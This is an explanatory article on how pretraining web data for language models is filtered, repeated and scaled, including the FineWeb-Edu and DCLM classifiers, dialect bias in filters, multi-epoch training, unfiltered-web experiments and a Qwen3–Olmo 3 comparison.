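Grading all 15 trillion tokens this way would have taken about 2 × 10^24 FLOPs, nearly three times the compute used to train Llama 3 8B. The team therefore trained a small classifier to imitate the grades. The classifier uses an existing embedding model to turn a passage into a list of numbers representing its content, then converts that list into a score with a linear formula fitted to 410,000 of the grades. Running the classifier over all of FineWeb took 6,000 H100-hours.

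The team kept pages that scored at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 9% of FineWeb. On 50,000 pages held back from training, the classifier agreed fairly well with Llama about which to keep. Its F1 score, which penalises both wrongly kept and wrongly dropped pages, was 82%.

After 350 billion tokens of training, the model scored 33% on MMLU with FineWeb and 37% with FineWeb-Edu. Guessing gives 25%, so the margin over chance grew by half, from 8 points to 12. On ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, the score rose from 46% to 57%. The big improvement on ARC is less surprising because the grading prompt asked for grade-school knowledge.

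Other skills improved less or got worse. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) applied the FineWeb-Edu classifier to a separate collection of web text and trained 1-billion-parameter models. Scores on the easier half of ARC rose from 62.2% to 71.9%, but scores on HellaSwag, which tests common sense about everyday situations, fell from 57.5% to 56.0%. Penedo and colleagues had seen the same trade-off and chose their threshold as a compromise. A lower threshold of 2 would have kept 5.4 trillion tokens. In *Nemotron-CC*, a later Nvidia project, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) trained 8-billion-parameter models on both versions. Both averaged 53.2% over ten tests, but the looser version scored almost 5 points higher on HellaSwag.

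### DCLM: a simple classifier and a large pool

DCLM's raw material, DCLM-Pool, contains 240 trillion tokens from all 200 billion documents that Common Crawl collected before 2023. Li and colleagues applied RefinedWeb's rules, removed duplicates, and then ran 416 experiments to find the best way to choose among the remaining pages.

FastText, one of the simplest filtering methods tested, worked best. It looks only at words and pairs of neighbouring words, and adds up a learned weight for each. With 1.4-billion-parameter models, it raised the Core score from 27.5 to 30.2. Asking a language model whether each page was useful gave 28.6. Using Google's old PageRank method to keep the pages most likely to attract links lowered the score to 26.1.

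The classifier's training examples mattered more than the choice of method. It learned from about 400,000 documents, half of them good examples and half random web pages. With Wikipedia articles as the good examples, 7-billion-parameter models scored 35.7 on Core. The best score, 41.0, came from combining highly rated posts on the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" with OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written mostly by GPT-4. Like phi, DCLM therefore depended on a stronger model, although people wrote most of the text it selected. Keeping the top 10% of pages worked better than keeping 15% or 20%. The resulting dataset, DCLM-Baseline, has 3.8 trillion tokens.

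The team then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on DCLM-Baseline plus some code and mathematics. The table compares it with other models, all tested by Li and colleagues.

| Model | Training tokens | Core | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 49.2 | 45.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 trillion | 57.6 | 66.2% |
| DCLM 7B, with code and mathematics | 2.6 trillion | 57.1 | 63.7% |
| 7B on DCLM-Baseline only | 0.28 trillion | 48.9 | 50.8% |
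| 7B on FineWeb-Edu only | 0.28 trillion | 41.9 | 37.3% |

The DCLM model came close to Llama 3 8B with 6.6 times less training compute. That ratio probably overstates the value of the data, because Meta trained Llama 3 8B far past the point where extra tokens help much. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, increasing an 8-billion-parameter model's training data from 2.6 trillion to 15 trillion tokens lowers its loss by only about 0.03. The DCLM model was also weaker at code and mathematics. The comparison with Llama 2 is more informative, since a model of the same size beat Llama 2 on MMLU with a seventh of the compute.

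DCLM-Baseline's classifier may explain little of its large lead over FineWeb-Edu. When Su and colleagues applied both classifiers to the same 13 snapshots, the resulting models scored 56.0% on MMLU with DCLM's classifier and 55.4% with FineWeb-Edu's. Wettig and colleagues also found that the two classifiers gave similar results, with FineWeb-Edu's slightly ahead on MMLU. Duplicates may account for some of the gap between the published datasets. Su and colleagues estimate that only 0.2 trillion of FineWeb-Edu's tokens are unique, compared with 1 trillion in DCLM-Baseline.

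### Later open datasets keep more text

Both datasets are now mainly baselines for newer work, though developers still use them. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) reports that FineWeb has more than 18.5 trillion tokens, and *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a new model trained partly on FineWeb-Edu.

Later teams have tried to keep more text without lowering its quality. Su and colleagues gave each page the highest of its scores from three classifiers. This classed 25% of the text as high quality, compared with 9–14% for each classifier alone. They also stopped applying the hand-written rules to high-scoring pages, because those rules had removed 18% of the best text. With rephrased pages added, their dataset, Nemotron-CC, reached 6.3 trillion tokens, including four times as much unique web text as DCLM-Baseline. Training on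 its best 1.1 trillion tokens gave an MMLU score of 59.0%, compared with 53.4% for DCLM-Baseline. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes an update with another 2.5 trillion tokens.

Some newer projects replace the single cut-off. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) labels 24 trillion tokens by topic, format, complexity and quality, so users can choose which pages to keep. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports better results from repeating the best pages more often than from a flat threshold. Wettig and colleagues sorted pages into 24 topics and 24 formats and adjusted the proportions before filtering. This raised the average score of models trained on data selected by the FineWeb-Edu classifier from 54.2% to 56.2%.

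By 2026, the gains over DCLM could be small. In *FLUX*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) report 32.14% on MMLU against 31.98% for DCLM, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their more useful claim is that they extracted 25% more text from the same crawl.

### What a quality score measures

The classifiers behind FineWeb-Edu and DCLM select largely different pages. In one snapshot, Su and colleagues found 11.4 million documents that at least one of the two rated as high quality, and only 10% of these had a high rating from both. If models trained on such different selections get similar benchmark scores, "quality" can't be a single property that both classifiers detect.

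In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, first titled "The Data-Quality Illusion", Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) tested the usual explanation for why filters work, which is that they pick pages resembling a set of high-quality examples. They filtered web text with varying strictness, using several sets of examples, including DCLM's, and trained 350-million-parameter models on the results. Stricter filtering usually raised scores on the easier half of ARC. If the selected pages resembled the examples, the models should also have become better at predicting the examples. But with every set except ARC's own questions, the loss on the examples fell at first and then rose as filtering became stricter. For two of the sets, the strictest filters gave a higher loss than no filtering.

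This happens because the classifier learns to tell the examples apart from ordinary web pages. In effect, it ranks each kind of page by the ratio of its share of the examples to its share of the web. Suppose news reports make up 10% of the examples and 10% of the web, while worked exam answers make up 1% of the examples and 0.01% of the web. The ratios are 1 for news and 100 for exam answers, so a strict filter keeps the exam answers and drops the news, even though news is ten times as common among the examples.

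Nait Saada and colleagues confirmed this by scoring the filter's own examples. As filtering became stricter, loss kept falling on the top-scoring tenth of the examples and rose sharply on the bottom tenth. The top-scoring examples were also the most similar to ARC's questions. The filter therefore improved on its own examples by giving low scores to those that resembled ordinary web text. In a related experiment, a model trained on a large high-quality set scored 50.1%, while one trained on pages filtered to match that set scored 53.8%.

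However, the filtered text was not better for every purpose. When Nait Saada and colleagues damaged documents by shuffling their tokens, training on less damaged text usually made a model better at predicting more damaged text. But training on pages the classifier scored highly didn't generally make a model better at predicting lower-scoring pages. They conclude that this kind of filter mainly brings a model closer to the tests.

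Researchers can produce that effect unintentionally by trying many filters and keeping the one with the best benchmark scores. *OLMoE* (2024) attributes DCLM-Baseline's strength on MMLU to experiments that targeted MMLU and similar tests. The effect also appears in FineWeb-Edu's choice of subjects. Wettig and colleagues found that FineWeb-Edu's classifier favours much the same topics and formats as a mixture optimised for MMLU. Copying the classifier's proportions of topics and formats, without scoring individual pages, kept up to 84% of the classifier's gain. DCLM's classifier relied much less on topic and format preferences.

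Selecting pages this way may produce benchmark gains that don't carry over to abilities the benchmarks leave out. This differs from contamination because the selected pages needn't contain any test questions. When Li and colleagues removed passages that overlapped with MMLU from DCLM-Baseline, the MMLU score rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.7%.

An Apple team deliberately targeted benchmarks in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), ranking web pages by their similarity to the benchmarks' training questions. Their models matched DCLM-Baseline's scores with 2.1 times less compute, but were somewhat weaker on broader abilities. When the team targeted 39 other benchmarks instead, the models' scores on the original ten still equalled or beat those of models trained on data from existing filters. Text chosen for a wide range of tests therefore seems useful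 beyond them.

### Filtering too much

An earlier study, Gao's *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021), found that a filter can be too strict. Gao imitated the classifier used for GPT-3, discarded between 41% and 93% of the pages, and trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on equal amounts of the remaining text. On most tasks with a clear trend, scores rose at first and then fell as filtering became stricter. Gao attributes the decline to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people optimise for it. The classifier's good examples were pages that Reddit users had linked to, and at high strictness it discarded text resembling books and medical abstracts.

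DCLM got its best results by discarding 90% of already cleaned pages, so no single level of strictness is right for every filter. The Apple team found that the best share to keep grows with compute, from 3% at 10^20 FLOPs to about 30% at 10^23. Gao's models used roughly 10^20 FLOPs, where the Apple result favours very strict filtering, so the early decline more likely came from a poorer choice of examples.

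Classifiers also respond to style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping their information. About 6–7% of the pages moved from below FineWeb-Edu's threshold to above it. Some may deserve the higher score, since rephrased text can be easier to learn from. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* reports clearer errors, in which its classifiers gave high scores to some translated advertisements and everyday conversations.

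### Whose writing the filters remove

There is good evidence that filters remove some dialects more than others. C4's developers deleted every page containing a word on a blocklist. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) found that this removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

Newer filters have the same problem. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 automatic filters and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than mainstream White English. They identified the dialect in 0.03% of FineWeb's documents and 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu's, so the educational filter cut the dialect's share to about a thirtieth. These percentages are uncertain because human readers found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the documents they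 checked.

*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) tested GPT-3's quality filter on articles from American high-school newspapers. According to *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, the study found that such filters also favour writing typical of wealthier and more educated groups, and that their scores don't correlate with whether a text is true or has won a Pulitzer prize.

Penedo and colleagues found that models trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted Wikipedia, scientific papers and code better than models trained on FineWeb, but predicted Reddit posts and tweets in African American English worse. A looser filter would only partly solve this, because transcripts of natural conversation in the dialect are scarce online even before filtering.

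## When good data runs out: repeating it, or training on the unfiltered web

A strict filter leaves less text than the largest models need. Under the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 1 trillion parameters needs 20 trillion tokens, but DCLM-Baseline has only 3.8 trillion. Training on it four times gives 15.2 trillion, which is still too few. Most developers also train on many more tokens than the rule recommends, so the real shortage is larger.

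A developer who runs short of good text can repeat it in training, loosen the filter and accept worse text, or stop filtering. The best choice depends on how quickly text loses value with repetition and how useful the rejected text is.

### What a second reading is worth

An epoch is one full pass through a dataset. Until 2023, most developers of large language models trained for a single epoch, and some researchers advised against reusing data at all. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) tested that advice by training more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 epochs.

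They assumed that each rereading of a token is worth a fixed fraction less than the reading before it. Adding up all the readings gives, approximately, this formula:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

- D′ is the effective data, meaning the number of fresh tokens that would have helped as much.
- U is the number of unique tokens.
- R is the number of repetitions, which is the number of epochs minus one.
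- R* is a constant that sets how slowly the value falls. The team's fit gave 15.4.

D′ then replaces D, the number of training tokens, in the Chinchilla formula. With R* at 15.4, each repetition is worth about 6% less than the one before. The first few repetitions therefore count almost in full, but D′ can never exceed 16.4 times U. The table applies the formula to DCLM-Baseline.

| Epochs | Value, in passes over fresh text | Effective tokens from DCLM-Baseline |
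|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 3.8 trillion |
| 2 | 2.0 | 7.5 trillion |
| 4 | 3.7 | 14.2 trillion |
| 8 | 6.6 | 25.2 trillion |
| 16 | 10.6 | 40.2 trillion |
| 40 | 15.2 | 57.6 trillion |
| No limit | 16.4 | 62.3 trillion |

On this estimate, six epochs of DCLM-Baseline would be worth the 20 trillion fresh tokens that the trillion-parameter model needs, but would take about 14% more training compute. However, the dataset contains many near-copies. If only about 1 trillion of its tokens are unique, as Su and colleagues estimated, then repeating them any number of times would be worth at most about 16 trillion fresh tokens, which is less than the model needs.

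The common rule that four epochs are safe comes from the same experiments. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single epoch on 178 billion unique tokens. In a separate test with 4.2-billion-parameter models, training for up to four epochs made no significant difference to benchmark scores. Further repetition still helped, but the returns shrank quickly after about 16 epochs.

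The formula cannot capture the harm that repetition can do. A model trained on the same text too often starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting new text, which is called overfitting. In a 44-epoch run by Muennighoff, the loss on held-out text began to rise midway through training. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, add a penalty for overfitting to the scaling law and find that strong weight decay reduces this penalty by about 70%. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, which makes memorising harder.

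A model can also be too large for its data. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a similar formula to parameters beyond the number that suits the unique text, and found that these excess parameters lose value about three times as fast as repeated tokens. A developer with little data should therefore prioritise more epochs over a larger model when adding compute. In the team's test with 25 billion unique tokens and a budget of 9.3 × 10^21 FLOPs, a model 27% smaller than the Chinchilla rule recommends reached a lower loss than one of the recommended size. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) adds the price of data to the calculation and similarly finds that as data becomes more expensive, the best plan uses a smaller dataset and more epochs.

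Computer code can also supplement scarce text. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of the training text with Python code without lowering the average score on 19 natural-language tasks. They suggest doubling a dataset by adding code and then training on the combined data four times, which should work about as well as having eight times as much unique data.

### Good pages again, or worse pages once

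The four-epoch rule compares repeated text with fresh text of the same quality. A developer who has strictly filtered the web has no fresh text of that quality left, only the pages the filter rejected.

The best filter for a short training run may be too strict for a long one, because longer training repeats the good pages more times. As a rough calculation, suppose a good page is worth twice as much as a rejected page on first reading. With R* at 15.4, the value of rereading the good page falls to half its initial value after about 11 repetitions. After that, the model would gain more from reading the rejected page for the first time. If the good page is worth ten times as much, the switch comes after about 35 repetitions.

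Goyal, Maini and colleagues showed this in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), using models that learn to match images with captions. They started with 128 million image-caption pairs and kept about 10% of them using the filter behind LAION, a public dataset. When training covered 128 million examples, counting repeats, models trained on the filtered data scored an average of 7.5 percentage points higher across 18 tasks than those trained on the unfiltered data. After about 450 million examples, the unfiltered data gave better results. By then, the model trained on filtered data had seen each pair more than 30 times.

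The best cutoff for a single filter changed in the same way. When the team ranked image-caption pairs by how well they matched, keeping the top 10–20% worked best at 32 million training examples, and keeping 40% worked worst. At 640 million, the order reversed. The exact point at which a looser filter becomes better may not be the same for language models, because these image models learn by comparing examples, and the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the dataset's size.

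Repeating filtered text has worked well for training language models. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) compared DCLM-Baseline with the RefinedWeb-style text it was selected from, which is about ten times as large. Their largest models had 12.6 billion parameters and trained on 252 billion tokens. The table gives these models' scores on Core, the average over 22 tasks, when those tokens came from one or more epochs of DCLM-Baseline text.

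| Epochs | Usual weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

Training for ten epochs lowered performance by 6.1 points at the usual weight decay, and doubling the weight decay recovered more than half of that. Without this adjustment, heavy repetition could do worse than a single epoch of the larger dataset, but with it, ten epochs of DCLM-Baseline did better at every compute budget the team tried.

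Small models trained on many tokens also tolerated more repetition than large models trained on few. Fang and colleagues warn that their result does not show that strict filtering is always better. If compute is much more plentiful than data, they expect that training on the larger dataset a couple of times would work better than repeating DCLM-Baseline many times.

A developer can also set the number of repetitions page by page. Fang and colleagues drew 280 billion tokens from DCLM-Baseline, including its near-copies, and made several training sets of 138 billion tokens from them. Models trained on a random sample that kept the original pattern of copies scored 34.1 on Core. The score rose to 40.4 with a training set that used each distinct page about three times, and to 41.2 with one that used up to five copies of the best pages and fewer of the others. Most of the gain came from removing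 accidental copies, and the rest from choosing what to repeat.

### Mixing repeated text with fresh text

Four epochs is also too low a limit when only part of the training text repeats. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, mixed a small "target" dataset, such as German text, with an effectively unlimited supply of general English text. They trained more than 2,000 models with 101 million to 805 million parameters. The number of readings follows from the mixture:

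readings = (target share × total training tokens) / unique target tokens

For example, if German makes up 15% of a 100-billion-token run and the developer has 1 billion German tokens, the model trains on each of them 15 times. Sedova and colleagues found that the best number of passes over the target text rose with the length of training and reached 15 to 20. The fresh English text slowed overfitting. Larger models overfitted sooner than small ones, but before that they reached a lower loss on the target text.

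Sedova and colleagues then treated high-quality English as the scarce target data. They ranked web pages with DCLM's classifier, took the top-scoring pages at different cutoffs, and mixed each selection with ordinary web text. The top 5% of pages gave the lowest loss early in training, but after about 5 billion tokens the top 10% gave a lower one. By 30 billion tokens, the loss was 2.33 with the top 10% and 2.80 with the top 1%, which contained only 26 million tokens. They measured this loss on the text that had trained the classifier, which ought to favour a strict selection.

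At ByteDance, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, built a formula for choosing such mixtures in advance. They removed near-copies from a large collection of English web text, sorted the rest into six buckets by quality score, and estimated how much "information" a model gains from each bucket:

information = f × M × log K × (1 − e^(−λR/log K))

- f is the information per token. In the fit, each bucket has about 40% as much as the bucket above it.
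- M is the number of unique tokens used from the bucket, and R here is the average number of times the model reads them.
- K is the total number of training tokens.
- λ is a learning rate that rises with the size of the model, so a larger model takes in more on the first reading and has less to gain from later ones.

The formula predicts the loss from the sum of the buckets. The team fitted it to 27 small training runs, then predicted the results of new mixtures and of models with up to 7 billion parameters. The average error was 0.15% and the largest was 0.96%. But different mixtures often produce similar losses, so ranking them is difficult even with errors this small. Across 25 new mixtures for one model size, predicted and actual losses had a correlation of 0.76.

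The table shows some of the formula's recommended mixtures when 500 billion source tokens are available. The last column is calculated from the recommended shares.

| Parameters | Training tokens | From the top 5% | From the next 15% | From the next 20% | Readings of the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion | 300 billion | 76% | 23% | 1% | 9 |
| 1.2 billion | 1 trillion | 50% | 49% | 1% | 20 |
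| 7 billion | 300 billion | 55% | 44% | under 1% | 7 |
| 7 billion | 1 trillion | 40% | 39% | 21% | 16 |

Larger models and longer training runs need a wider range of text, as the experiments with images suggested. Even so, the recommended mixtures use almost nothing from the lower 60% of the source. This is partly because Liu and colleagues measured loss on five question-answering benchmarks, including MMLU and ARC, which resemble the pages that quality classifiers rate highly. Their collection had also been through basic cleaning, so the result is weak evidence about the raw web.

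### Filtering changes the scaling law

In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that these formulas oversimplify by treating a better dataset as if it were a larger one, with more effective tokens. They prepared 23 versions of web text, 14 by filtering or removing duplicates and 9 by using model-written text. They trained more than 2,000 models, with 100 million to 8 billion parameters, and fitted a separate Chinchilla formula to each version.

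All five constants changed with the dataset, including the exponents, which set how quickly the loss falls as the model or the data grows. Because the exponents differ, the dataset that is best in small experiments can fall behind at larger scales. The fitted curves often crossed, and the ranking of the datasets also depended on whether compute, model size or data was the limiting resource.

This is a problem for contests such as DCLM. Its small-scale rankings held up with larger models, but its organisers increased the supply of text along with model size, so entrants never ran out of text. A developer with a fixed supply of text has less reason to trust rankings from small experiments.

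The best number of tokens per parameter also depended on the dataset, differing by a factor of up to 182 when Ardalani and colleagues extended their curves to the compute Meta used to train the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. That figure is unreliable. The largest model in the experiments had 8 billion parameters, and for the five filtered datasets in this comparison, the fits put the loss that would remain with unlimited resources between 0.05 and 0.50. The refitted Chinchilla formula puts it at 1.82. Different test texts may explain some of the gap, but such low estimates make predictions far beyond the tested model sizes less trustworthy.

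### Training on everything

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Christopher Mohri, John Duchi and Tatsunori Hashimoto at Stanford tried removing the filter altogether. They asked which dataset gives the lowest loss with unlimited compute. For each dataset, they tried many model sizes and training lengths and kept the best result.

Nobody could run that search on all of Common Crawl, so the team took random samples, or pools, of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from DCLM's 240-trillion-token collection. They trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters. On the smallest pool, they compared the unfiltered text with five filtered versions.

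| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with at least two common English words such as "the" | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Pages without too many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% |
| English | Pages that a classifier identifies as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass all of these rules and several others | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | The best of those pages, after removal of duplicates | 2.1% |

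The main measure was average loss on three text collections: C4, FineWeb-Edu and a set of model-written textbooks and articles. All three are far cleaner than the raw web, so the test did not favour unfiltered training.

The unfiltered pool gave the worst results with little compute but the best with enough. It beat all five filters only when models had at least 330 million parameters and made many passes over the data, and larger models reached that point sooner. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the pool had the lowest loss, 3.37. The 15-million-parameter model never did as well on the pool as on data from the four looser filters, and its curves showed no sign that it would.

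DCLM-Baseline was at a disadvantage here because 2.1% of 670 million tokens is about 14 million. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 100 million DCLM-Baseline tokens, more than the RefinedWeb version contained. The unfiltered pool still gave better results with a large enough model and enough training.

### Shuffled pages and random strings

The team added two kinds of junk to the pool to find out how much bad text a model can tolerate. For the first, they invented 10,000 words from random letters and strung them together into documents. For the second, they took web pages from outside the pool and shuffled the words on each page.

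Both kinds hurt the smallest model, but the damage shrank as models grew, and the shuffled pages eventually helped. At 330 million parameters, models trained on the pool plus shuffled pages overtook those trained on the pool alone after about 11 billion tokens. The only exception was the mixture with eight times as much shuffled text as ordinary text, which was still improving when training stopped.

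Shuffled pages can help because they show which words occur together. A page about France still contains "Paris" after shuffling, even though its sentences make no sense. The random strings contain no such information, but a large model can easily tell them apart from real text.

Mohri and colleagues illustrate the role of model size with a much simpler model, a matrix factorisation that passes every input through a limited number of internal channels. Suppose the training data contains several unrelated tasks, some useful and some junk, and each task needs one channel. A model with enough channels can learn all the tasks without interference, but one with too few keeps only those that reduce the total error most, which may include junk. The real models behaved much like this, although this does not prove that they work the same way inside.

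Training on shuffled pages had one lasting drawback. The first word of a page doesn't show whether the page is shuffled, so the model trained this way had no advantage there and gained one only as more of the page became visible.

False statements are harder to separate from good text. A page that calls Copenhagen the capital of France looks like any other page, so a model that reads enough such pages will learn the wrong answer. The team's analysis suggests that a filter helps if it removes false statements at a higher rate than true ones. To see how common false statements are, the team searched Common Crawl for pages related to questions from four MMLU subjects and had GPT-5 mini judge them. Pages that supported the correct answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by at least ten to one in every subject. But these were textbook subjects such as astronomy and genetics, and the ratio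 could be much worse for health rumours or politics.

### How much compute the full web would need

The amount of training needed for the unfiltered pool to outperform the RefinedWeb version rose faster than the size of the pool. With a 1-billion-parameter model, it took about one epoch at 670 million tokens, three at 2 billion and ten at 10 billion, so a pool 15 times as large needed about 150 times as much training. On the largest pool, an 80-million-parameter model never did better with the unfiltered data. Larger models needed fewer epochs, which partly offsets the trend.

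Mohri and colleagues used these crossing points to estimate how much compute it would take for training on all 240 trillion tokens to beat training on RefinedWeb's selection from them. They got about 10^30 FLOPs whether they assumed 600 training tokens per parameter or four epochs. That is roughly 2,000 times their estimate of the compute behind current frontier pretraining, 5 × 10^26 FLOPs. The cluster in the earlier Chinchilla example, which could train a trillion-parameter model in 139 days, would need more than 3,000 years. The team also cites a forecast of 10^29 FLOPs for the largest runs in 2030, a tenth of the compute required.

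The agreement between the two estimates offers limited reassurance, because they imply very different models, both far larger than any tested. By the 6 × N × D rule, 10^30 FLOPs at 600 tokens per parameter means a model with about 17 trillion parameters, trained for about 42 epochs on the pool. At four epochs, it means about 170 trillion parameters. The largest model in the experiments had 7 billion parameters, and the largest pool was 24,000 times smaller than the full collection. The estimate also applies only to RefinedWeb's filter, since the team did not extend the comparison with DCLM-Baseline to larger pools.

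Several other conditions could change the result. All the models were dense, meaning they used every parameter for every token, while most of the largest open-weight models are now mixtures of experts. The team did no post-training, so the effect of unfiltered text on a finished assistant is unknown. The collection ends before 2023 and contains little AI-generated text. A small random sample also contains far fewer duplicates than the whole web.

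### Why filters still pay at smaller budgets

The no-filter result is compatible with the gains from FineWeb-Edu and DCLM because the experiments differed in how much unused good text was available. In DCLM's contest, raw text was so plentiful that each bad page chosen took the place of a good one. In the Stanford experiments, the models had already trained on every good page many times, so adding a bad page only had to help more than repeating a good one again.

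Every training run at today's scale is much closer to the first case. A small developer rarely has the compute to train on even the filtered web more than a few times, and gains most from choosing its data well. The Stanford result matters more to the few companies with the most compute, and even for them the crossing point is far off.

A developer can also keep the weaker pages and repeat the better ones. Mohri and colleagues gave every page in the pool equal weight, so their experiments show that discarding pages eventually hurts performance, but they don't show that a model should train on a page of spam as often as on a textbook. In *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026), which again concerns models of images and captions, filtered data alone worked best for short training, while a mixture of filtered and unfiltered data worked best overall.

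Current practice is moving towards looser filters rather than none. *CuraWeb* (2026), a web dataset, dropped five common cleaning rules that removed too many useful pages. It also lowered the minimum share of alphabetic characters on a page from 80% to 26%, because the old threshold removed scientific text. Pages on mathematics, science and code now skip the hand-written rules, and a model assesses their quality instead.

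## Qwen3 and Olmo 3: two open families built on very different amounts of data

The experiments on filtering and repetition changed only the training data. Comparing finished models is a less controlled but more practical way to test how much data a good model needs. Qwen3 and Olmo 3 suit this comparison because they include models of nearly the same sizes, documented in detail, though newer models have come out since, including Alibaba's Qwen3.5 in February 2026. Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025 after training it on 36 trillion tokens, which it has not published. Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025 after training it on about 6 trillion tokens, and published that data along with its code and snapshots of the models during training.

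### Parameters, tokens and compute

*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes six dense models, with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, and two mixture-of-experts models. Olmo 3 comes in two dense sizes. The table lists estimated training compute, calculated as 6 × active parameters × tokens.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Estimated FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
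| Olmo 3 7B | 7 billion | 6.1 trillion | about 870 | 2.6 × 10^23 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | 5.8 trillion | about 180 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 4,500 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | 36 trillion | about 1,100 | 6.9 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3 235B | 22 billion | 36 trillion | about 1,600 | 4.8 × 10^24 |

At similar sizes, Qwen3 took six to seven times as much compute to train as Olmo 3. Even Qwen3 8B took about one and a half times as much as Olmo 3 32B, which has four times as many parameters. Ai2 puts the cost of its 32B model at $2.75 million, based on 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips at $2 per chip-hour. This estimate excludes the research that led to the final recipe.

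### How each team chose its data

Alibaba trained Qwen3 on over 30 trillion tokens of general text in 119 languages, then about 5 trillion with more science, code, reasoning and synthetic text, and finally hundreds of billions from long documents. Trillions of tokens came from PDFs, which one Qwen model transcribed and another cleaned up. Earlier Qwen models also generated trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and answers, instructions and code. The team labelled over 30 trillion tokens by educational value, subject and other properties. It then ran experiments on small models to choose the mixture by individual example, whereas most developers set a share for each source.

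The report doesn't list the sources of its training data or give the share of each kind of text. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*, which collects the company's disclosures, quotes the same general descriptions.

Olmo 3 was trained in similar stages, but its paper, *Olmo 3*, gives the exact contents of each. Web pages made up 76% of the data in the main stage, scientific PDFs 14%, code 7% and mathematical text most of the rest. For the web pages, the team started with 252.6 billion Common Crawl documents. Rules and a language filter left about 39 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The team then sorted these by topic into 24 groups and divided each group into 20 quality levels.

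To set the share of each topic, the team trained many 30-million-parameter models on different mixtures. For each test, it fitted a formula that predicts a model's score from its mixture, then searched for the mixture with the best predicted average. It did not let any category repeat more than about four to seven times. The chosen mixture had a much larger share of science, mathematics and software pages than the web does. When the team trained 1-billion-parameter models on it, results got worse on only 13 of 54 tasks.

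The team followed the main stage with "midtraining", a short stage on 100 billion carefully chosen tokens, more than half of them synthetic. These were under 2% of the 7B model's training tokens, but they raised its average mathematics score from 23.5 to 59.8 and its coding score from 19.8 to 31.9. The choice of data made a 33-point difference in mathematics between two other mixtures of the same size, tested with the same model and amount of training. Training on the one without mathematics, code and worked reasoning gave a score of 27.5. Training on the other, which had extra amounts of all three and no question-and-answer data, gave 60.8, but scores on non-science multiple-choice questions were about 8 points lower than with the final mixture.

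### Base models

A base model has finished pretraining but not post-training. Ai2 tested its own base models and Qwen3 8B with the same prompts and scoring. The last two rows show tests that Ai2 set aside until development was over.

| Test | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 54.7 | 67.2 | 61.9 |
| Coding | 30.7 | 46.1 | 39.7 |
| Multiple choice, science | 66.4 | 78.8 | 74.5 |
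| Multiple choice, other subjects | 78.2 | 84.8 | 85.6 |
| Reading and open-ended questions | 72.5 | 71.1 | 79.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 37.3 | 50.3 | 49.7 |
| DeepMind Math | 23.7 | 47.7 | 29.6 |

Qwen3 8B is well ahead of Olmo 3 7B except on reading and open-ended questions. Olmo's small lead there comes mainly from reading tests such as DROP and CoQA, and Ai2 had written midtraining data to improve the skills they test. Similar targeting may explain why Olmo trails by 12 points on the MATH benchmark but by 24 on DeepMind Math, since Ai2 had generated 100 new problems from each of 7,500 MATH training questions. Alibaba may have done something similar, but outsiders can't tell.

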